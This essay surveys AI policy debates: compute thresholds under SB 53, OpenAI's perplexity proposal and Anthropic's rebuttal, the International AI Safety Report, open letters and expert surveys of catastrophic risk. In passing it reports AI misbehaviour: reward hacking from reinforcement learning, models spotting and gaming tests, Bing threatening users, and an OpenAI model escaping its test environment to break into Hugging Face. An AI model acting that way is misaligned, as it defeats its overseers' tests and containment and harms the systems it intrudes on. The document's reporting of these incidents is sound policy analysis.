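The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters at a time, and for these only the active parameters count. If a trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure for the full network. The formula also leaves out later training. Under SB 53, the model in the second row of the table would exceed the threshold if its developer used a little over 10²⁵ further operations on reinforcement learning.

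### What the threshold misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei described to senators, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The models that fall below a fixed threshold would therefore become more capable every year.

Anthropic supplied strong evidence of this on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Outside estimates had been much higher. The figure includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN called the news bad for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring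 large computing clusters. A commenter replied that because the claim covers only most of the models, the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

SB 53 would not treat models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations as frontier models. A large company that has trained even one model above that threshold must publish a safety framework, but it must publish a report with a new release only if the new model also exceeds the threshold.

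Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to gain ability with less computing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, since followers also copy published methods and buy similar training material. Legislators have tried to address distillation directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The EU's law counts the computation used to generate artificial training data toward its computing threshold.

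Reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first stage of training, has become much more important since legislators adopted the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though the timing does not prove that these changes caused it. SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but those operations may add more ability than the same number used in pre-training.

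Computing thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses after release. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem when its user pays for more computation, so the same model can be more dangerous when a rich criminal uses it than when a poor one does. Drafters cannot solve this by adding the two kinds of computation together. Computation during use can replace some training, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that how much training a given amount replaces may vary by task.

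Some critics say thresholds cover too much. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his view that smaller firms and independent developers would struggle more than large laboratories to pay for compliance. The article put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests the gap is much smaller for many of them, because a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is at less than ten times the cutoff. Sacks's concern about cost remains, but legislators could address it with a revenue test, as California did.

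### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept many of these criticisms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the number as an initial filter and considers replacements such as capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* says the threshold is attractive mainly because it makes it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly. Bommasani and colleagues similarly wrote that if legislators use training compute at all, it may work best as an easy way to find developers who deserve a closer look.

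The argument that a computing threshold works as a first filter fits Europe's law better than California's. In Europe, a developer above the threshold can contest the result, and the scientific panel can flag a model below it. In California, the threshold alone determines which models are covered, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it. This gap is serious because later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, but nobody has to examine a dangerous one that it missed. A first filter should therefore be set low, with light initial duties, but Sacks objected to a low threshold.

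Officials also need a way to change the computing threshold as algorithms improve. Canadian MPs had faced a similar choice between putting details in the Act and leaving them to regulations, which are more flexible, and American opponents of regulation distrust that flexibility too. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would impose its full licensing scheme only on companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An early critic accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI but still called it awful because the regulator could change the thresholds.

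According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California also still has to decide which companies the rules should cover as it carries out SB 53.

### Capability tests and company size

A capability test is a more direct measure of what legislators care about than a computing threshold is. A law meant to prevent cyberattacks, for example, can cover models that are good at finding software flaws. Bommasani and colleagues thought capability thresholds were promising but did not know which tests regulators could trust. Test results also arrive late, after the developer has trained the model and perhaps after someone has stolen it.

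Testing during training would reduce the delay. In November 2026, a second group of experts convened by Newsom, including Gillian Hadfield, recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state would still have to decide whose models to test, because testing every small model would be expensive. The group also wanted developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), which would tell officials about a risk they can't see from the size of a training run.

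Company size is easier to measure but less closely related to risk. The panel noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by number of employees, while a size threshold could catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Counting users works better for harms that grow with use, such as biased decisions about jobs or benefits. However, users can be counted only after release, and the developer of an open model may not know how many there are.

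### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. When a language model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Perplexity is e, about 2.718, raised to the average loss per token, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. An average loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.72 equally likely tokens. An average loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 2.46.

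OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.14) began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expected new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to pass limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to the proposal in the post or in early coverage.

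Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. Pachocki thought AI might lead to many discoveries about pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027. Developers could then build far more capable models without using more computation, and a computing threshold would not reflect the improvement.

He also listed the measure's weaknesses. Developers test on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve. It also does not measure reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's chart shows hardly any improvement in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved a great deal over those years.

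### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, praised OpenAI's openness but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Both Faisal and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, give the figures behind his main objection. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

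| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores, because OpenAI used more reinforcement learning on the later ones. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Anthropic, which produced the scores, competes with OpenAI, but Epoch's index also shows progress speeding up at about the same time. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses reasoning.

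According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Training compute is harder to disguise because the data centre's owner has its own records. A regulator would also have to choose the text for the test. If officials published it, developers could train on it, but if they kept it secret, companies could not check in advance whether they complied.

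He also warned that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers did not intend, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where lower is better, the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. These scores only modestly support building larger pre-trained models because, as Kaplan acknowledged, models have become better at noticing when they are being tested.

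Alongside loss, he would track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry legislators than a count of operations is, but a developer cannot calculate any of them before it starts training.

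## The International AI Safety Report and the dispute over evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures on perplexity within two weeks of each other and disagreed about how useful the measure was. Scientists have tried to answer such questions for legislators in joint reports, and they have also pressed together for particular policies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people cite in comments to US federal agencies, borrows names for these two roles from research on science policy. An honest broker gives policymakers more options by presenting a range of views and new findings, while an issue advocate supports one policy and presents evidence that narrows the options. Bengio plays both roles, as he chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose writers recommend no specific policies, and has signed open letters asking for bans.

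### How the report began

At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support the report. An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), concluded that no existing technique gives "quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced general-purpose models. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and was the work of 96 experts. More than 100 contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was published in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

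The writers have struggled to keep up with the technology. They finished the first edition on 5 December 2024, but before it came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had beaten every earlier system on several hard tests. Bengio added a note admitting that he had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. His team then published two shorter updates in 2025 instead of waiting for the next edition.

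### Who writes it and which governments back it

More than 30 people write the report under Bengio and two lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to senior advisers, such as Hinton and Russell, and to non-profits and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A panel of advisers nominated by governments also comments. The writers decide which suggestions to adopt, so no government or company can veto a sentence. Mila and Britain's AI Security Institute supply the administrative staff. The British government owns the copyright, but Bengio wrote that it had agreed to leave the scientists completely independent.

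Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers for the first edition. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and the United States nominated someone from the Commerce Department. The list for the second edition has the same countries except the United States. In November 2025, Bengio (2025) still counted 30 countries in *Second Key Update*, which suggests that the Americans withdrew late. Bengio said that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The list therefore omits the country where most leading AI companies are based, although many of the writers work at American universities.

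Contributors do not have to agree. In the first edition they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any one of them. Where opinion is divided, the writers describe the range. In the 2026 edition they considered it plausible that AI progress before 2030 would stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They also reported that some economists expect new jobs to replace lost ones while others expect lower employment and wages. The summary omits how many experts hold each view, so a legislator cannot tell from it whether one side is a small minority.

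The writers still choose which subjects to cover. In 2026 they concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues explained that the evidence on frontier risks was the most limited and that other bodies covered the broader harms. A Canadian MP looking for evidence on biased hiring software, one of the main subjects of the 2024 hearings, would find less in the 2026 edition.

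### How the report reaches legislators

The clearest official use of the report is in California. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing for Newsom's panel, took from it the phrase "evidence dilemma" and their definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI that equals or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks. The two groups overlapped considerably. Bommasani, a lead writer for the panel, also helped write the international report. Percy Liang and Dawn Song, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, were senior advisers to both, and Bengio reviewed the panel's draft. The citation is therefore weaker evidence of the report's influence than one by people who had not worked on it.

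The report's findings also enter hearings through Bengio himself. In March 2026 he told Canadian MPs that companies cannot mathematically guarantee how their systems will behave, which is almost exactly what the interim edition concluded. The MPs heard this in a short statement, as one witness's opinion rather than a finding that experts from 30 countries had reviewed.

In June 2026 the British High Commission in Ottawa hosted a discussion of the second edition for people from government-linked AI policy organisations. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, Bengio opened the meeting by video and said Canada had much to gain from advanced AI but much to lose if others used it unsafely or to dominate the country economically. Participants then mostly discussed a coalition of middle powers, possibly led by Canada, that would set rules for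 AI companies without the United States or China. One adviser doubted that Canada had any leverage alone, saying that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Another participant had heard from staff at American AI companies that they did not consider the US government reliable on safety.

The meeting shows how quickly a discussion of neutral findings becomes one about policy. The discussion is hard to trace further because everyone except Bengio spoke on condition that reporters not identify them, and BetaKit's account mentions no MP or senator.

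### The UN panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and the UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity and write the findings themselves, whereas government nominees to the International AI Safety Report only advise its writers.

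The UN panel covers more ground, with seven subject areas in its preliminary report of July 2026, including human rights, culture and child safety, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The report also covered industry concentration. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

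The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all 193 member states. At the first session, in Geneva that July, the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the UN has so far scheduled only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

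### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the systems' effects. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

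Regulating early and waiting both have drawbacks in North America. California's computing threshold may already be too rigid, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it. Canada waited, and had no general AI law when millions of people began using chatbots.

The dilemma is worst for risks that nobody has yet observed on a large scale. The International AI Safety Report found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities, but evidence about future capabilities came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards against biological misuse to new models before they had proof that the safeguards were needed, a choice that legislators find difficult to make.

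Better tests would make the choice easier, but testing is becoming harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold useful information.

Published figures also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. The UN panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, by the time a legislator read the half-hour figure a year later, the true figure would be three to eight times as high.

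### A high standard for "highly committal" laws

In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, Liang, Song and 14 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote its main condition: before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The 17 researchers set four milestones:

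- a classification of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it
- a classification of possible policies
- a blueprint matching policies to conditions in society

The case for this standard is strongest when a law is expensive and hard to reverse. If SB 1047 had led companies to keep their models closed, as Li predicted, a later amendment could not have made up for the years of work university researchers had already lost.

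Others extended the argument to almost any new rule. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to stick with existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risks. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor also argued against applying the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm, to AI. They thought policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of future risks.

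### Why waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence governments are waiting for is biased. Companies know the most about their systems and decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the one Russell described to US senators, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained what had caused it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and openly racist answers are easier to count than subtle bias in the words a model associates with different groups. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded, so a good safety record may reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster.

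They add that AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers who produce the evidence. Five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal, including Li, Liang and Stoica, had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. The omission was serious in an article about regulating the industry, but it doesn't refute the argument. The other 12 researchers, for whom Casper and colleagues list no such ties, also signed the proposal.

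Their comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker. They pair a 1965 statement to Congress, in which a doctor said there was too little evidence to act on smoking, with a 2024 letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren and others against SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but people also ask for more evidence when they sincerely need it, so similar wording cannot show whether someone is stalling.

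The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it doesn't justify postponing process rules, because registering models, documenting risks and reporting incidents would give governments the missing evidence.

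Such rules would also change what companies write down. Lawyers often advise firms not to put known dangers in writing, because an opponent in court could obtain the document. If a law requires the document and lets outsiders examine it, the firm has a reason to make sure the document describes careful work.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals and checked how many each of seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025:

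| Jurisdiction | Fully met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| United States | 1 | 2, proposed only |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |

Canada and the United States each met only one of the goals, to have a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since imposed some of the other duties on large developers.

The authors consider the cost of registering a model "practically negligible", but they did not measure it, and some of their other goals would cost more. An independent risk assessment requires qualified assessors and trustworthy tests, and this is where the science is weakest. Legislators would also have to decide which companies the rules cover.

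### What the two sides agree on

The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. The 2024 proposal applied its high standard only to highly committal policy, and the same article called for registration, testing and incident reporting. Stephen Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in these measures and that its milestones were too vague to tell when researchers had reached them. In their own paper, they thank Bommasani and Song for discussions. Casper and Bommasani had also both worked on the International AI Safety Report.

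In July 2025, all 17 researchers co-authored an article in the journal *Science* with Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer of the California panel. This time, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), they argued that policy should help to produce scientific evidence as well as draw on it. They wrote that policymakers can treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to speed up research. Casper and colleagues had made much the same point in February.

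Both groups therefore want developers to disclose more about their models and report serious incidents. The California panel, which Li co-led, also supported legal protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and Casper's list includes both. Most of SB 1047's duties were process rules in Casper's sense, but its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk was substantive, and the groups still disagree about rules of that kind.

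Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about its training compute supports the shared position. Legislators had been debating computing thresholds for three years without such figures. A duty to report computing use, one of Casper's 15 goals, would have given officials those figures.

Neither side has said how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. The last of the four milestones, a blueprint of policies for different conditions, comes closest because it would settle the question in advance. Casper and colleagues dismiss the blueprint as a description of what regulators already do. But few existing laws specify a finding that would trigger stricter duties, and legislators who included one would not have to reopen the debate after each worrying test result.

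### A proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

Stanford HAI, the institute that Li co-directs, said in its summary of the *Science* article that policymakers could also help scientists reach consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) suggests that this happen through NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He separates producing evidence, which researchers do constantly, from synthesizing it, which he thinks the International AI Safety Report does best. He argues that nobody has the job of finding out what AI scientists agree on.

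His model is the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments nominate its experts, who meet repeatedly and reach agreement by argument rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they express uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods and publish dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. For NeurIPS he proposes three cheap trials: a year-round working group, a special category for policy papers, and conference debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

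He would start with two questions that come directly from legislation. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. They are also divided over computing thresholds. A joint answer to either question would help legislative drafters more than another general warning about risk.

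Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists were too, and that people who disagree about the dangers can still agree on better ways to measure them. He is less convincing on independence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and the conference depends heavily on industry funding. He believes organisers could handle this as they handle conflicts of interest in peer review, where a reviewer can step aside from a paper, but most of an industry cannot step aside from a question about its own regulation.

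He also acknowledges a criticism of the climate panel, that its search for consensus favours outcomes with firm numbers and neglects extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The climate panel has also produced six main reports in 37 years, which would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI.

### What open letters have asked for

Scientists who sign an open letter do not need consensus across the field, only enough names to attract attention. The requests have varied widely since 2023:

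| Letter | Signatories | Request | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and others | Six-month pause on advanced AI development | No pause |
| May 2023 | Hundreds, including Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | No request specific enough to check |
| September 2025 | More than 200, including 10 Nobel laureates | Binding international "red lines" in operation by the end of 2026 | No such agreement |
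| October 2025 | More than 1,500 | Ban on developing superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | No ban |
| October 2026 | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | International body for containment standards and incident reports | No such body |

The March 2023 letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. All three witnesses at the Senate hearing that July had signed the May statement, but they were prominent enough that senators might have invited them anyway.

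By 2025 the demands had become stronger. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, noted that Musk, Altman and Amodei had each signed one of the 2023 texts but not the red-lines letter, and attributed this to its demand for binding rules. That may explain some absences, but Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory testing in 2023. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* observed that the letter did not specify the red lines. Many of the same people had supported an earlier statement that listed some, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or launch cyberattacks on their own. Russell had given senators a similar list in 2023. Transformer expected little concrete action, mainly because of American opposition.

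The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best humans at almost every task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, as well as strong public support. Russell told reporters that this was really a proposal to require adequate safety measures. If Bommasani is right, no institution exists that could declare such a consensus. The signatories were unusually diverse and included Pascale St-Onge, a former Canadian heritage minister, and the American right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Such breadth could help persuade politicians that the idea is popular, but it is weak evidence of what scientists think.

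### The containment letter of October 2026

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other platforms. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. On 13 October about 400 scientists, nearly 70 of them Canadian, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures that would eventually be made public. They also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Six large technology companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists considered these insufficient.

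OpenAI's August letter on the same threat, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, focused on strengthening the defences of hospitals, water plants and other likely targets. The scientists put the main duty on the organisations that develop and test the models.

Yann LeCun did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. Most of the letter's proposals are compatible with his view, since engineers in other industries also need containment standards and incident reports. Legislators can therefore adopt them without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction, which makes this letter easier for them to use than the earlier ones.

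Before the letter appeared, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and the release of models, with a system for reporting incidents, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026). The letter may have strengthened his case. Four days before the letter's release, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

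## Forecasts and probabilities given to legislators

Most of the open letters asked legislators to act on a danger but gave no estimate of how likely it was or when it might arrive. Legislators ask about both in hearings, and some witnesses answer with numbers. On 23 March 2026, Bengio told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that in a recent poll of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought the chance of a catastrophic outcome was greater than 10 per cent. He said the catastrophe could come from disastrous abuse of AI's power or even from rogue superintelligences. The first MP to question him asked about jobs and timing rather than the poll.

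### The poll behind the 40 per cent

Bengio did not name the poll. The best match is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and published in a journal in October 2025, five months before he testified. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before and offered to pay them to take part. Of these, 2,778 did, a response rate of about 15 per cent.

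In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Thirty-eight per cent gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent. The median for that outcome was 5 per cent and the mean 9 per cent.

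Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. The preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the averages:

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
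| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Bengio's 40 per cent is a fair rounding of the first or last row, with two small differences. He said "greater than" 10 per cent, whereas the survey included people who answered exactly 10 per cent, a popular round number. The question behind the 38 per cent did not distinguish between harm from people abusing AI and harm from AI acting by itself.

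The answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the group that estimated the narrower risk gave higher figures. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

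About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it doesn't show what the people who never replied think.

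### What the sentence does not say

If 60 of 100 researchers in a poll put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other 40 put it at 20 per cent, the mean is 8.6 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. If those 40 say 50 per cent instead, the mean rises to 20.6 per cent and the median stays at 1 per cent. Bengio's sentence would be true of both polls.

If 40 per cent of researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent, their mean estimate could be anywhere from just over 4 per cent (40 out of 100 answer slightly more than 10 and the rest answer zero) to 46 per cent (40 are certain of catastrophe and the rest answer 10). The typical researcher puts the chance at 10 per cent or less, since 60 per cent of them do. An MP who hears the result in a five-minute statement might easily mistake it for a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

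Whether a legislator should use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median is the middle researcher's estimate, and it doesn't change with how high the highest estimates are. The mean gives weight to those estimates, which is reasonable for someone who thinks that any of the respondents might be right. In the 2023 survey, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25 per cent, which helps to explain why the mean was higher than the median.

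### Newer surveys and different questions

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports results from a December 2024 survey, presumably the same one, in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 per cent or less, the median was 10 per cent, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Between 25 and 50 per cent of respondents must therefore have answered more than 10 per cent, so Bengio may have meant this poll. On the Washington state television programme *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited a similar median but described it as the chance that AI "kills us all". The AI Impacts questions also cover outcomes in which people survive without power, and Grace admits that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents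 assigned to literal extinction.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The survey asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, against 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. Both surveys can be right, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 4,260 usable responses came from about 4 per cent of the people invited. The paper's reported response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the questionnaire.

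In a much smaller poll from October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more, according to *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report by Alliancy. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

Forecasts depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues note that in a 2022 forecasting study, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting other events, gave 0.38 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a version of an AI Impacts question, which was put to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject.

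The definition of catastrophe also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that, if things continued as usual, 18 of the risks were each more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A catastrophic result meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. A witness who quoted this study to a committee alongside the AI Impacts survey would be comparing damage on that scale with human extinction.

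### How soon?

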